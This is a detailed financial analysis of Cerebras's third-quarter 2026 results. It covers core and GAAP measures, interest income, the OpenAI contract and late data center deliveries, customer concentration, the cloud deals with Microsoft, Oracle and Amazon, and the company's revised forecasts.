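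So the forecast was probably a core one, and cloud revenue probably came in slightly low. The $5 million gap is too small to mean much, especially as the analysts who forecast hardware revenue may not be the same ones who forecast the total. The hardware surprise is larger and holds whether or not the forecast was a core one. It is also less reassuring, because Cerebras books a hardware sale all at once, so a delivery in late September instead of early October moves the revenue from the fourth quarter to the third.

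### Why the gross margin was 20%

Cerebras's gross margin was 20%, so it kept about $42 million of its $210.8 million in GAAP revenue after direct costs. The warrant deduction reduced both revenue and gross profit by $36.4 million. Pass-through billing added $16.4 million to revenue and, judging by the second quarter, less than $0.5 million to gross profit. Without these two effects, gross profit was about $78 million on core revenue of $230.9 million, a gross margin of 34%.

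The core gross margin must have been higher than that, because it also excludes share-based pay for the staff who build systems and run data centers. Most of the $155.1 million of share-based pay went to other employees, such as engineers designing new chips. If 5% to 10% of it counted as a direct cost, the core gross margin was between 37% and 41%. Cerebras had forecast 38% to 40%, and the second-quarter figure was 41%. On this estimate, the margin that worried Citi fell by at most about four percentage points from the second quarter.

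Yicai's comparison of a 20% gross margin with 35.7% is therefore on the wrong basis and misleading, although the same news flash compared revenue on the right basis. In August 杨 reported that analysts expected a third-quarter gross margin of 36%, and compared it with the company's core forecast. (The article mistakenly calls the April-to-June results third-quarter ones too, but the forecast it cites is for the right period.) An analyst forecasting the GAAP margin would have had no reason to choose a number that high, because warrants and pass-through billing had cut the second-quarter GAAP margin to 23% or less, even before share-based pay.

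证券时报 reported that the cloud business's gross margin had improved greatly while the hardware margin was under pressure, but gave no percentages. Warrants explain at least some of that pressure. Deducting 20% from revenue, about the share deducted for hardware, would lower a 40% gross margin to 25%, even if the machines cost no more to make.

Better cloud margins would matter more, because they fell to 42% in the second quarter. It is harder to tell whether they have risen since then, as 证券时报 seems to have compared the third quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

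### A smaller operating loss than forecast

The core operating margin was −14%, compared with Cerebras's forecast of −25% to −23%. It exceeded guidance by much more than revenue did. The following table shows the steps from GAAP gross profit to the core result.

| Third quarter of 2026 | $ million |
|---|---|
| GAAP gross profit | about 42 |
| Running costs | −266.2 |
| **GAAP operating loss** | **about −224** |
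| Add back stock-based compensation | +155.1 |
| Add back warrant deduction | +36.4 |
| **Core operating loss** | **about −32** |
| Income from outside operations | about +62 |
| **Core net profit** | **+29.8** |

The company's forecast had implied a core operating loss of about $52 million. The extra $16 million of revenue, at a gross margin of 39%, explains only about $6 million of the $20 million improvement. The remaining roughly $13 million must have come from lower running costs, unless the gross margin was well above the range estimated here.

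The totals don't show why Cerebras's running costs were lower. The company may have become more efficient, which would be good news. Or it may only have hired people or paid for chip development later than planned, which would be less encouraging because the spending will appear in a later quarter.

Cerebras's core operating loss, which excludes the cost of shares for employees and customers, hardly changed. It was $32 million in the third quarter, compared with about $34 million in the second, while revenue rose by $21 million.

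### The surprise profit came from the bank balance

Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026) gave a "surprise profit" as one of two reasons for the rise in the shares. This was the core net profit of $29.8 million, which Cerebras reached by adding about $62 million of income that did not come from selling or renting out computers, as the table shows.

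That income was almost certainly interest, mostly on the money from the share sale. The amounts and dates fit closely. Cerebras received about $6.38 billion, before fees, in the middle of May. Subtracting the operating result from the net result gives the income from outside operations in each quarter of 2026:

- About $1 million in the first quarter, before the share sale.
- About $27 million in the second, when Cerebras held the new money for roughly half the quarter.
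- About $62 million in the third, when it held the money throughout.

Earning $62 million a quarter on $6.38 billion is a return of about 3.9% a year, which is plausible for bank deposits and short-term government debt. The actual rate would have been somewhat different, because Cerebras also held other cash and was spending heavily on equipment.

The income from outside operations is more likely to be interest than a one-off accounting gain, the main alternative. It is nearly the same on both measures, about $63 million under GAAP and $62 million on the core measure. Interest would appear in both, but companies normally leave one-off gains out of adjusted figures. It is still reasonable to suspect a one-off gain, because one produced the large profit of the second quarter of 2025.

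Interest is a poor guide to Cerebras's business, although it is real income that belongs to the shareholders. Cerebras also intends to spend the cash that earns it. At an annual rate of 3.9%, every $1 billion spent on machines and data centers reduces quarterly interest by nearly $10 million. If Cerebras had held no cash, its core result would have been a loss of about 13 cents a share.

This weakens the link that Reuters drew between the profit and investors' worries about AI spending. Investors worry about whether AI companies will keep paying for computing, and the interest Cerebras earns on its own savings does not show whether they will. The raised sales forecast is much more relevant.

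### Which results to compare with the forecasts

The core net profit works out to 12 cents a share, and the GAAP net loss was 67 cents a share. Analysts had forecast a loss of 14 cents. Reuters compared that forecast with the core profit and reported a "surprise profit", while 24/7 Wall St. compared it with the GAAP loss and called the result a big miss.

| | Forecast | GAAP result | Core result |
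|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ million) | 214.7 | 210.8 | 230.9 |
| Gross margin | 35.7% | 20% | 37% to 41% (estimated) |
| Earnings per share | −14 cents | −67 cents | +12 cents |

Cerebras's results show three beats on the core figures, if the gross margin estimate is right, but three misses on the GAAP figures.

The revenue forecast should be compared with the core column, because it falls within Cerebras's range for core revenue. The average forecast was $212 million when the company published that range in August, according to 杨, and later moved into the range.

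The forecast loss of 14 cents a share, or about $34 million, can't be a proper GAAP figure, because the warrant deduction alone came to 15 cents a share and share-based pay to another 64 cents. It doesn't fit the core measure very well either. Cerebras had forecast a core operating loss of about $52 million, and extending the second quarter's interest income to a full quarter would have given about $53 million. These amounts nearly cancel out, so a careful analyst should have predicted a core result close to zero.

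Analysts may have underestimated the interest. Or the average may mix core and GAAP forecasts, which happens easily when a company has only recently listed and brokers have not settled on one way of treating share-based pay. A few GAAP forecasts would be enough to skew it. If eight analysts predicted a core result of zero and two predicted a GAAP loss of 70 cents, the average would be a loss of 14 cents.

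The 12-cent profit is still the better of the two results to compare with the forecast. However, the size of the surprise, 26 cents a share, is unreliable because only about 8 cents of it reflects the business, from a $20 million improvement in the core operating loss.

### August's miss and November's beat

The same confusion makes the August and November results look more different than they were. News outlets reported a miss in August, but most November headlines were about beats, including EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026).

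| Revenue, $ million | Forecast | Core result | GAAP result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | about 194 | 209.9 (8.2% above) | 180.1 (7.2% below) |
| Third quarter | 214.7 | 230.9 (7.5% above) | 210.8 (1.8% below) |

The second-quarter forecast in the table is the company's own. Cerebras beat the forecasts on the core measure in both quarters, by almost the same percentage. It missed them on the GAAP measure both times, so a journalist who used the same measure throughout would have reported the same result for each quarter.

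More journalists may have chosen core revenue in November partly because the GAAP miss had become so small.

Cerebras's revenue beat forecasts twice by nearly the same amount. Investors sold the shares the first time and bought them the second, so the size of the beat can't explain the different reactions.

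## The OpenAI contract, late data centers and reliance on three customers

The November report also gave investors a good reason to sell. Cerebras disclosed it was late delivering computing to OpenAI, whose contract makes up most of its backlog, and that the delay had started to cost it money.

### What OpenAI agreed to buy

Cerebras and OpenAI signed their agreement in December 2025 and announced it in January. OpenAI committed to buying 750 megawatts of inference computing. The amount is given in megawatts because the power supply usually limits how many machines a data center can run.

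Cerebras (2026) set out the main terms in its prospectus. It must deliver the capacity in tranches between 2026 and 2028, each by an agreed date. OpenAI rents each tranche for three or four years and can extend that to five. It also has an option on another 1.25 gigawatts, which Cerebras would deliver by the end of 2030. The commitments are take-or-pay, meaning OpenAI must pay for delivered capacity even if it doesn't use it.

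Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) put the contract's value at more than $10 billion, citing people familiar with the matter. Cerebras now values the same 750 megawatts at more than $20 billion. The backlog supports the higher figure. If OpenAI had committed only $10 billion, other customers would have had to account for about $15 billion of the March backlog, though Cerebras's entire 2025 revenue was $510 million.

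At a contract value of $20 billion, each megawatt brings in about $27 million over its term, or $6.7 million a year if the term is four years and $8.9 million if it is three. With all 750 megawatts running, OpenAI would pay between $5.0 billion and $6.7 billion a year. In August, Cerebras forecast core revenue of $880 million to $890 million from all its customers in 2026.

Very little of this capacity was running in the third quarter. OpenAI accounted for 34% of revenue, or about $72 million. At the prices above, that would pay for roughly 32 to 43 megawatts over the quarter, about 5% of what OpenAI has ordered.

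### The loan and the warrant

OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1.0 billion in January to help it expand manufacturing and data centers. The loan carries 6% interest, about $60 million a year at first. Cerebras can repay it in cash or in computing, and OpenAI waives the interest on any part repaid in computing. Cerebras repays the loan in equal installments over three years, starting once it has delivered all of the first 250 megawatts. The full loan is due by the end of 2032.

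The loan also makes losing the contract riskier for Cerebras. If the agreement ends for any reason other than a serious breach that OpenAI fails to correct, Cerebras may have to repay the whole loan at once. OpenAI can also take control of the bank account that holds the loan money.

In addition, OpenAI received a warrant for 33.4 million Cerebras shares at a price of almost zero. It earns the shares in stages.

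| Condition | Shares (millions) |
|---|---|
| Cerebras receives the loan | 4.5 |
| Cerebras's market value averages more than $40 billion over 30 days, or OpenAI pays certain fees | 5.6 |
| Agreed delivery dates for computing, up to 2 gigawatts | 23.4 |

OpenAI earned the 4.5 million shares in January and has almost certainly earned the 5.6 million as well. With about 220 million shares in existence, a market value of $40 billion works out to about $182 a share, and the price stayed above that for most of the first six weeks of trading. Together, the two blocks were worth about $980 million at the closing price on 12 November, nearly as much as OpenAI had lent.

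The remaining 23.4 million shares give OpenAI a reason to keep buying, because it gets all of them only if it takes the full 2 gigawatts. The shares it has already earned give it much less reason to. The warrant expires soon after OpenAI's last purchase commitment ends, but OpenAI could exercise the earned part beforehand for a few dollars.

### How much of the backlog is OpenAI's

Cerebras reported a backlog of about $26.1 billion as of 30 September, up from $25.4 billion at the end of June. OpenAI probably accounts for at least about three-quarters of it. The exact share depends on how far the contract exceeds $20 billion and on how much Cerebras subtracts for the warrant.

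The backlog grew by about $0.7 billion in the quarter even though Cerebras recognized $0.2 billion of revenue. New and extended contracts therefore added at most $0.9 billion, compared with at most $0.6 billion in the second quarter. The figures are upper limits because revenue from pay-as-you-go customers never enters the backlog. The additions are large for a company of this size, but they hardly change OpenAI's share of the backlog.

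At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Cerebras would need about 31 years to work through its backlog. The backlog shows that Cerebras has found a buyer, but gives little indication of how soon the company can collect the money.

### What happens when a delivery is late

Cerebras described the consequences of a late delivery in its quarterly filing for July to September. They come in four steps:

1. Cerebras misses the agreed date for a tranche.
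2. It has 30 days to put this right.
3. If it is still late, service credits start to build up. These reduce what OpenAI will pay.
4. After 90 days, either company can cancel the late tranche.

The credits began on 1 October, before any allowance for excused delays. If they start as soon as the 30 days end, Cerebras was due to deliver the tranche by about 1 September. The right to cancel would then have begun on about 30 November if the 90 days run from the missed delivery date, or on about 30 December if they run from the start of the credits.

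The credits started on the first day of the fourth quarter, so they did not affect the third-quarter results. Any excused delays would push the start date back and reduce the total. Delays are usually excused when their cause is outside the supplier's control, but Cerebras warned in its prospectus that delays caused by data center providers might not count. It also warned that any penalties those providers pay might not cover what Cerebras owes its customers.

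Suppose, as an invented example, that a tranche of 20 megawatts earns $8 million per megawatt a year, or about $440,000 a day, and Cerebras delivers it 90 days late. The delay postpones about $39 million of fees. If the credit applies for the last 60 days of the delay, it costs Cerebras another $2.6 million at 10% of the daily fee, or $13 million at 50%. Unless the credits are very generous, the postponed revenue matters more in the short run. But Cerebras may eventually collect the postponed fees if the rental term starts at delivery, whereas it loses the credits for good.

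A cancellation would cost much more. In the example, a four-year contract for the tranche would have brought in $640 million. Cerebras would still have the machines and probably the lease on the building, since its data center leases are long and hard to end. Fast computing is scarce enough that it might find another customer quickly.

Cerebras can also cancel, and might want to if a site were so late that the credits were using up the profit, or if another customer would pay more. But OpenAI has more to gain from the right to cancel, because it can use the threat to ask for a lower price, particularly now that it can run fast models on other chips.

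#### How much is at stake

Cerebras expects the capacity either company could cancel in 2026 to be less than 5% of the total. If the total is the committed 750 megawatts, as seems likely, that is less than 37.5 megawatts, worth up to about $1 billion of the $26.1 billion backlog over the life of the contract.

It is large compared with current revenue, though. At the prices above, 37.5 megawatts would earn $250 million to $330 million a year, more than a quarter of the core revenue Cerebras forecast in August for all of 2026. OpenAI was paying for about 37.5 megawatts in the third quarter. A delay of that size would help explain why Cerebras expected flat cloud revenue in the fourth quarter.

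The 5% limit covers only 2026. Cerebras has to deliver most of the 750 megawatts in 2027 and 2028, when each tranche will have its own deadline. If the company is late with the first and smallest deliveries because it could not find enough space, it may well be late with the bigger ones.

In May, Cerebras warned in its prospectus that OpenAI could end "a portion or all" of the agreement if deliveries missed their deadlines. The right described in November applies to a single late tranche, but that doesn't show that OpenAI has lost the right to end the whole agreement. Doing so would remove most of the backlog and could force Cerebras to repay $1 billion immediately.

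OpenAI seems unlikely to end the contract over a delay affecting less than 5% of the capacity. It would lose the chance to earn the rest of its Cerebras shares and would have to find other fast computing when suppliers are short of sites. A smaller order or a lower price is a more realistic danger.

### Land, power and late contracts

Feldman, the chief executive, blamed shortages of land and power rather than chips, Reuters reported. There is good evidence for this explanation, though it is also convenient for a chipmaker because it implies that the product works and customers want more of it.

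The shortage of data center space was already visible in June, long before the missed date. *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites* (Dina, 2026) linked it to the lower margins that Cerebras was forecasting. Hardware sales also suggest that Cerebras was short of space rather than chips. Every system it sells is one it can't install in its own cloud, so if chips had been scarce, it would probably have held systems back for its late OpenAI tranche. Instead, core hardware revenue rose slightly in the third quarter and beat forecasts by about a third.

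Cerebras's systems need liquid cooling and a great deal of power, and many sites require long and expensive alterations. OpenAI's contract also requires Cerebras to meet security standards and to spread the capacity over a set number of data centers, with a minimum amount at each campus. Cerebras might therefore be unable to deliver a 40-megawatt tranche by using 10 megawatts of spare space in each of four cities.

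But Feldman also gave a more specific reason. Sina Finance (2026) quoted him as saying that OpenAI's first capacity was behind schedule because contracts for data center space had been delayed. That suggests that Cerebras signed for the space too late, rather than that a builder fell behind, which would have been largely outside its control. A shortage makes contracts harder to get, but Cerebras agreed to the delivery dates in December 2025, when the shortage was already widely known.

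Inexperience probably contributed to the delays. Cerebras said in its prospectus that it had little experience judging data center providers. Some of its earlier choices had proved unsatisfactory and led to disputes. Landlords also want financial guarantees from young companies, and Cerebras arranged a credit line for these in April 2026, less than five months before the date it apparently missed.

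In August, Cerebras had 600 megawatts of data center capacity under contract, less than OpenAI's 750 megawatts alone. The comparison is a little harsh, because OpenAI's deliveries run into 2028 and Cerebras had time to sign more leases. But as the late tranche shows, a signed lease is only a start, because the building still needs power, cooling and machines before it earns anything.

### Paying for the machines

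Cerebras has enough cash for now. It ended March with $3.3 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Energy Mag's *Cerebras Systems Reports Q1 2026 Revenue of $193.4 Million* (2026). That included the money from OpenAI's loan. The share sale brought in another $6.2 billion after fees. Subtracting tax payments on employees' shares and spending on equipment leaves roughly $8.5 billion to $9 billion at the end of June, not counting cash its operations generated or used.

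The OpenAI contract could still cost Cerebras more than that, according to a crude estimate based on its spending so far. Cerebras bought $383 million of property and equipment in 2025, mainly for its cloud, and $549 million in the first half of 2026. Its quarterly cloud revenue rose from $24 million in the last quarter of 2024 to $142 million in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to about $470 million more revenue a year. Cerebras therefore spent about two dollars on equipment for each extra dollar of yearly cloud revenue. At that rate, it would need $10 billion to $13 billion of equipment to earn the $5.0 billion to $6.7 billion a year that OpenAI would eventually pay.

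The true cost could be well below this estimate, because some of the equipment bought by June was not yet earning revenue and the newer CS-4 systems should deliver more computing per dollar. But part of the rise in cloud revenue came from supporting machines that customers already owned, which needs little equipment. Excluding that revenue would raise the estimate.

Cerebras doesn't need all the money at once, because fees from the early tranches can help pay for the later ones. But if a tranche opens three months late, its fees also arrive three months late, while Cerebras may already be paying for the machines and the building.

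Cerebras warned in the prospectus that it expected to need "significant additional capital" for its cloud business. Its bank credit line started at $250 million and could be used only for guarantees to data center landlords and developers. After the share sale, the line could grow to $850 million for general use if Cerebras met the banks' conditions, but that is less than a tenth of the $10 billion bill.

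Cerebras could take out larger loans. Its credit line is secured by most of its assets, but not by leased infrastructure or assets set aside for securitization, a way of borrowing against future income. Cerebras could therefore offer other lenders the machines in a data center and the fees OpenAI will pay for them as collateral. Those lenders would care a great deal about whether OpenAI can pay and whether it can cancel, so a late tranche may make borrowing more expensive.

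Selling more shares would avoid debt but has become less attractive. Raising $5 billion took 27 million shares at the offering price of $185. At $97.75, it would take 51 million, increasing the number of shares by almost a quarter.

### Three customers, 79% of revenue

In the third quarter, Cerebras got 38% of its revenue from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, 34% from OpenAI and 7% from G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. G42 accounted for 85% of revenue in 2024. The table compares the latest quarter with an average quarter of 2025, using dollar amounts calculated from the percentages.

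| | 2025: share | 2025: $ million per quarter | Third quarter of 2026: share | Third quarter of 2026: $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBZUAI | 62% | 79 | 38% | 80 |
| G42 | 24% | 31 | 7% | 15 |
| OpenAI | in "all others" | in "all others" | 34% | 72 |
| All others | 14% | 18 | 21% | 44 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **127** | **100%** | **211** |

Cerebras has made progress in reducing its reliance on its two Abu Dhabi customers, which its accounts treat as related to each other. They supplied 86% of revenue in 2025 and 45% in the latest quarter. Revenue from smaller customers more than doubled, even though the 2025 figure for "all others" includes anything OpenAI paid that year.

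In dollars, MBZUAI still pays about as much as it did in 2025, and its share of revenue fell only because OpenAI's payments raised the total. Third-quarter GAAP revenue rose $75 million from a year earlier, and OpenAI supplied about $72 million of the quarter's total. If OpenAI paid little or nothing in the year-earlier quarter, before it signed the contract, revenue from all other customers rose only about 2%, from $136 million to $139 million.

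The warrant deduction makes that comparison somewhat unfair to Cerebras. Adding back the hardware part of that deduction, $17.1 million, raises the growth from other customers to about 15%. This is respectable but far below the 70% growth in core revenue that Cerebras reported for the whole company.

The $80 million from MBZUAI exceeded the quarter's total GAAP hardware revenue of $68.9 million, so at least $11 million of it must have come from cloud and support services. OpenAI's $72 million was about half of cloud revenue, assuming it bought no hardware. If MBZUAI postponed an order, hardware revenue could fall sharply for a quarter, while problems with OpenAI would hurt the cloud business, which is the part that is growing.

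MBZUAI also creates a payment risk. At the end of 2025 it owed 78% of what customers had yet to pay Cerebras on past bills. OpenAI's bills have been small so far, but its future ones are very large. A take-or-pay clause protects Cerebras if OpenAI loses interest in its chips, but much less so if OpenAI runs short of money.

OpenAI's share of revenue will almost certainly rise if the contract goes well. For it to stay at 34% once all 750 megawatts are running, other customers would have to pay Cerebras about $10 billion to $13 billion a year, up from about $560 million now. The Microsoft deal could narrow that gap, but OpenAI is likely to remain the largest customer for years unless Cerebras fails to deliver.

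The contract also limits where Cerebras can look for replacement customers. It bars the company from selling certain products and services to some of OpenAI's named competitors. Other AI developers are among the few companies that might want hundreds of megawatts of very fast computing.

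## The cloud deals with Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon

The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, are among the few other buyers big enough to reduce Cerebras's dependence on OpenAI. By 12 November Cerebras had agreements with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft. It expected the services or revenue to start in 2027, so the deals probably added little to the third-quarter results.

### What is known about the Microsoft deal

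Cerebras announced a cloud partnership with one of the three largest cloud providers but did not name it, 证券时报 reported. Feldman then identified it as Microsoft. Amazon, also one of the three, was already a customer. Feldman told CNBC that Cerebras and Microsoft had signed the agreement in October and that he expected revenue to begin in the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes. He promised more details in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026).

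Cerebras did not say how much the deal was worth or how much computing it covered, and none of these reports quotes anyone from Microsoft. It is also unclear whether Microsoft will offer Cerebras computing to customers of Azure, its cloud, or keep it for its own products.

The start date is weak evidence that Microsoft will put the machines in its own buildings. Cerebras would not start adding data center space until December at the earliest, according to ServerNews, so using Microsoft's buildings would make it easier to earn revenue within six months of signing. Feldman also said Cerebras was looking at ways to finance growing demand. That is weak evidence against Microsoft buying the machines outright, because Cerebras would need less financing if its customers did so, but the OpenAI contract alone could explain the need.

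The Microsoft deal may also reduce Cerebras's reliance on OpenAI by less than it seems to. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure. If it runs those models on Cerebras machines, Cerebras will have another large customer, but its sales will still depend on demand for OpenAI's models.

### Amazon and Oracle

Amazon announced its partnership with Cerebras in March 2026 and plans to offer the company's fast inference on Bedrock, a service through which Amazon's cloud customers use models from many developers. In its August results release, which StorageNewsletter (2026) reproduced, Cerebras said it expected to bring the technology to Bedrock in the first quarter of 2027, about a year after the announcement. Microsoft's deal would have to move much faster to bring in revenue in that quarter.

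Amazon also received a warrant for Cerebras shares, which will reduce the GAAP revenue from the deal.

Oracle announced its deal on 27 October. *Oracle will offer Cerebras AI computers in its cloud from 2027* (Dina, 2026) reports that Oracle will offer a service in 2027 that runs on Cerebras computers in its own data centers. The partnership extends to Oracle's Dedicated AI Clusters, groups of machines reserved for one customer, according to *В Oracle Cloud Infrastructure появятся ускорители Cerebras* (ServerNews, 2026).

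Oracle did not say how much Cerebras hardware it would use. It also announced deals with Nvidia and Intel at the same conference. It planned to deploy chips from SambaNova, another specialist in inference, according to *SambaNova and Oracle Collaborate to Bring High-Performance Inference to Oracle Cloud Infrastructure* (2026). "AI inference demands choice," said Mahesh Thiagarajan, the president of Oracle's cloud business. Oracle seems to want to offer customers a range of chips, and its first order from Cerebras may well be modest.

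Even a modest order from Oracle could add significantly to Cerebras's revenue. Oracle plans $70 billion of capital spending in the year to May 2027. One percent of that is $700 million, about three-quarters of the core revenue that Cerebras now expects for 2026.

| | Amazon | Oracle | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | March 2026 | 27 October 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| Expected start | First quarter of 2027 | 2027 | First quarter of 2027 (revenue) |
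| Who sells the service | Amazon, through Bedrock | Oracle | Undisclosed |
| Who owns the machines | Unclear | Undisclosed, but they will be in Oracle's data centers | Undisclosed |
| How Cerebras earns money | Unclear | Undisclosed, possibly by selling hardware | Undisclosed |

The Amazon entries are marked "unclear" because the available descriptions fit several arrangements. In its first-quarter release, Cerebras called the deal a multi-year partnership to bring its fast inference to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Cerebras could do that by selling machines to Amazon or by renting them out.

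ServerNews, summarizing another outlet's report, noted that Cerebras's third-quarter hardware revenue did not include the Oracle agreement. This is slight evidence that Cerebras will count Oracle's payments as hardware revenue.

### Why ownership matters

An invented example shows how much these missing terms matter. Suppose a cloud company wants 30 Cerebras systems, which again sell for $3 million each or rent for $1 million a year.

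| Arrangement | Revenue in first full year | Added to backlog at signing | Who pays for the machines up front |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud company buys them | $90 million | $90 million | The cloud company |
| It rents them for four years | $30 million | $120 million | Cerebras |
| Cerebras supplies them for a share of users' fees | Depends on use | Nothing, unless there is a guaranteed minimum | Cerebras |

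A sale would suit Cerebras best now. It would bring in cash early, and the customer would have to find the building and the power, which Cerebras has struggled to do for OpenAI. A share of users' fees could eventually earn Cerebras more, but the company would bear the risk that few people use the service.

Cerebras has a busy first quarter of 2027 ahead. It expects to launch on Amazon's Bedrock and begin earning revenue from Microsoft while it moves from its CS-3 system to the CS-4, and it still has to deliver OpenAI's delayed computing capacity.

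### Disaggregated inference

The Bedrock service will use disaggregated inference, in which one kind of chip reads the user's prompt and another writes the answer. Cerebras has similar partnerships with the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia. The process has four steps:

1. A prompt arrives, perhaps 10,000 tokens long. GPUs or similar chips process many of its tokens at once, a stage called prefill.
2. Prefill produces a key-value cache, a set of intermediate results that the model will need whenever it refers back to the prompt.
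3. A network carries the cache to the Cerebras machines.
4. The Cerebras machines write the answer one token at a time, a stage called decode.

The division makes sense because the two stages depend on different parts of a chip. During prefill, a chip can use each weight it reads from memory for thousands of tokens, so speed is limited mainly by arithmetic, which GPUs do well. Decode depends mostly on memory speed, where the wafer is strongest.

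The CS-3's external links run at 150 gigabytes a second, so a 15-gigabyte cache would take at least a tenth of a second to transfer between the chips. A machine that writes 1,000 tokens a second could have produced 100 tokens in that time. The cache also takes up memory while the machine writes, and the model's weights may already fill most of the wafer's 44 gigabytes. Long prompts make it more useful to move prefill to other chips, but they also slow the transfer and worsen the memory shortage.

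#### The partnerships with AMD and Nvidia

AMD (2026) announced its partnership with Cerebras on 23 July. Cerebras plans to install AMD's Helios GPU racks in its own data centers and offer the combined service first through its own cloud, in the second half of 2026. This makes AMD a supplier to Cerebras rather than another large customer. Amazon will use its own Trainium chips for prefill.

The partnership with Nvidia is more surprising. Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026) noted that for two years people had presented Cerebras as one of the few companies that could challenge Nvidia. NVIDIA (2026) announced the partnership on 1 December, almost three weeks after the results, so it cannot have influenced the November rise in the shares. The partnership pairs Nvidia's GB300 racks with the CS-3 and coordinates them with Nvidia's Dynamo software.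 The companies planned to offer the service in Cerebras's cloud before the end of 2026 and had begun installing systems in customers' own data centers.

This could make Cerebras machines easier to sell to hyperscalers, which already own many Nvidia GPUs. They could add Cerebras systems beside those GPUs and switch the GPUs between prefill and other work as demand changes. But it also gives Cerebras a narrower role than its investors may have expected. If Cerebras sells only the decode stage, Nvidia also earns money from the same installations. Nvidia described the product as one for "the premium range of the inference market".

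#### The claimed fivefold gain

Cerebras's marketing chief, Julie Choi, claimed that disaggregation gives five times the throughput in the AMD pairing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Disaggregated AI inference with Cerebras and AMD* (2026). In its August release, Cerebras then promised "the same 5x throughput benefits" on Bedrock.

Throughput is the total number of tokens a system produces for all its users. A system can have five times the throughput by serving five times as many people, without increasing the speed each user sees. A headline listed by ServerNews said that Cerebras machines in Amazon's cloud would accelerate inference fivefold, which could suggest that each user would get faster responses.

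A gain of that size is plausible. Suppose a Cerebras machine working alone spends 80 of every 100 seconds reading prompts and the other 20 writing answers. If other chips take over the reading, it can write for all 100 seconds and produce five times as many answers. The gain would be twofold if it had spent 50 seconds reading, and tenfold if it had spent 90. The gain therefore depends heavily on how long the prompts are compared with the answers. AI agents tend to have long prompts because they carry a growing record of their work from one step to the next.

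This calculation leaves out the cost and power use of the chips that read the prompts. If those chips use as much electricity as the Cerebras machines, the whole installation produces only 2.5 times as much per megawatt. Cerebras is short of data center capacity, so output per megawatt matters more to it than output per wafer. NVIDIA also promised greater throughput per megawatt.

AMD's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are also unlikely to produce exactly the same gain on real workloads. The fivefold figure is probably a supplier's estimate for favorable conditions.

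### Are the deals small?

Wheatley argued that the small increase in Cerebras's backlog did little to ease concerns that its deals with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft were small. The backlog is poor evidence for that concern, though the concern may be justified. Cerebras counted its backlog on 30 September and signed the Microsoft contract in October, so the $0.7 billion increase over the quarter does not include that contract. According to ServerNews, the $26.1 billion total also excludes the Oracle deal.

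New and extended contracts added at most $1.5 billion to Cerebras's backlog in the second and third quarters combined, so any firm commitments that Amazon first made in those six months came to no more than that. The real limit is probably lower, because OpenAI also expanded its agreement in the third quarter. The limit doesn't cover any commitments Amazon made by the end of March, which were already in the backlog, or fees that depend on use, which never enter it.

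Cerebras gave no value for the Microsoft deal, which is better evidence that the deals are small compared with OpenAI's. It had advertised the OpenAI contract as worth more than $20 billion, and after its shares fell by half, it would have had good reason to publish another figure like that. Microsoft may have insisted on secrecy, but a contract close to the size of OpenAI's would have been hard to keep secret.

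Cerebras's forecasts for 2027 support the same conclusion. In August, management expected core revenue to more than double in 2027, according to Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call*. Based on the 2026 forecast at the time, that meant more than about $1.8 billion. In November, after signing Oracle and Microsoft, it expected revenue to triple, to about $2.85 billion. The forecast therefore rose by at most about $1.1 billion. The two deals could explain only part of that increase if Cerebras also became more optimistic about its other customers. They could account for more than the increase only if Cerebras had lowered its expectations elsewhere, perhaps because of the late data centers.

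An extra $1 billion a year would be more than Cerebras expects to earn from all its customers in 2026. The deals could therefore change its business considerably, even if they are small compared with OpenAI's contract and tiny for Microsoft or Oracle.

The backlog for 31 December should be the first to include any firm commitments from Oracle and Microsoft. A large increase from those two companies would show that the deals are big, but a small one wouldn't rule that out, because Cerebras might be earning fees that depend on usage.

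## The forecasts for the fourth quarter and for 2027

Cerebras forecast a much stronger fourth quarter than analysts had expected, even though the Oracle and Microsoft deals should bring in little revenue before 2027. Most of the improvement seems to come from selling machines. The cloud business, which accounts for most of the backlog, will barely grow that quarter.

### Old and new forecasts

| Core measure | August forecast | November forecast | Consensus before the report |
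|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-quarter revenue | about $269 million (implied) | $310 million to $330 million | $271 million |
| Fourth-quarter gross margin | about 42% (implied) | 47% to 49% | 42.1% |
| Fourth-quarter operating margin | about −26% (implied) | close to break-even | |
| 2026 revenue | $880 million to $890 million | $940 million to $960 million | about $887 million (calculated) |
| 2027 revenue | more than triple 2026, or above $2.66 billion | triple 2026, or about $2.85 billion | $2.92 billion |

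Cerebras published no fourth-quarter forecast in August, but subtracting the first-half results and the third-quarter forecast from its full-year forecast gives the implied figures. These are almost identical to the consensus, which suggests that analysts had based their forecasts on the company's. Beating the consensus and raising the August forecast were therefore the same good news.

The forecast for the operating margin improved most. 证券时报 reported that Cerebras expected its core business to nearly break even, but gave no percentage. The August forecast had implied a core operating loss of about $70 million for the quarter. Higher gross profit accounts for about $40 million of the improvement. The other $30 million or so must come from lower running costs than Cerebras had planned in August, when its forecast implied they would rise from about $120 million a quarter to more than $180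 million. As with the third-quarter savings, it is unclear whether these will last.

### How much of the increase was new

The midpoint of the 2026 revenue forecast rose $65 million, from $885 million to $950 million. Part of the increase reflects the third-quarter result, which investors could already see.

| $ million | August | November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-year forecast (midpoint) | 885 | 950 | +65 |
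| First-half result | 401 | 401 | 0 |
| Third quarter | 215 (forecast) | 231 (result) | +16 |
| **Left for the fourth quarter** | **269** | **318** | **+49** |

(The midpoint of the published fourth-quarter range is $320 million. The $2 million difference comes from rounding.)

About three-quarters of the increase was therefore new revenue expected in the fourth quarter. In August, by contrast, Cerebras raised its full-year forecast by $25 million, but $16 million of that came from the second-quarter beat, leaving only $9 million of extra revenue for the second half.

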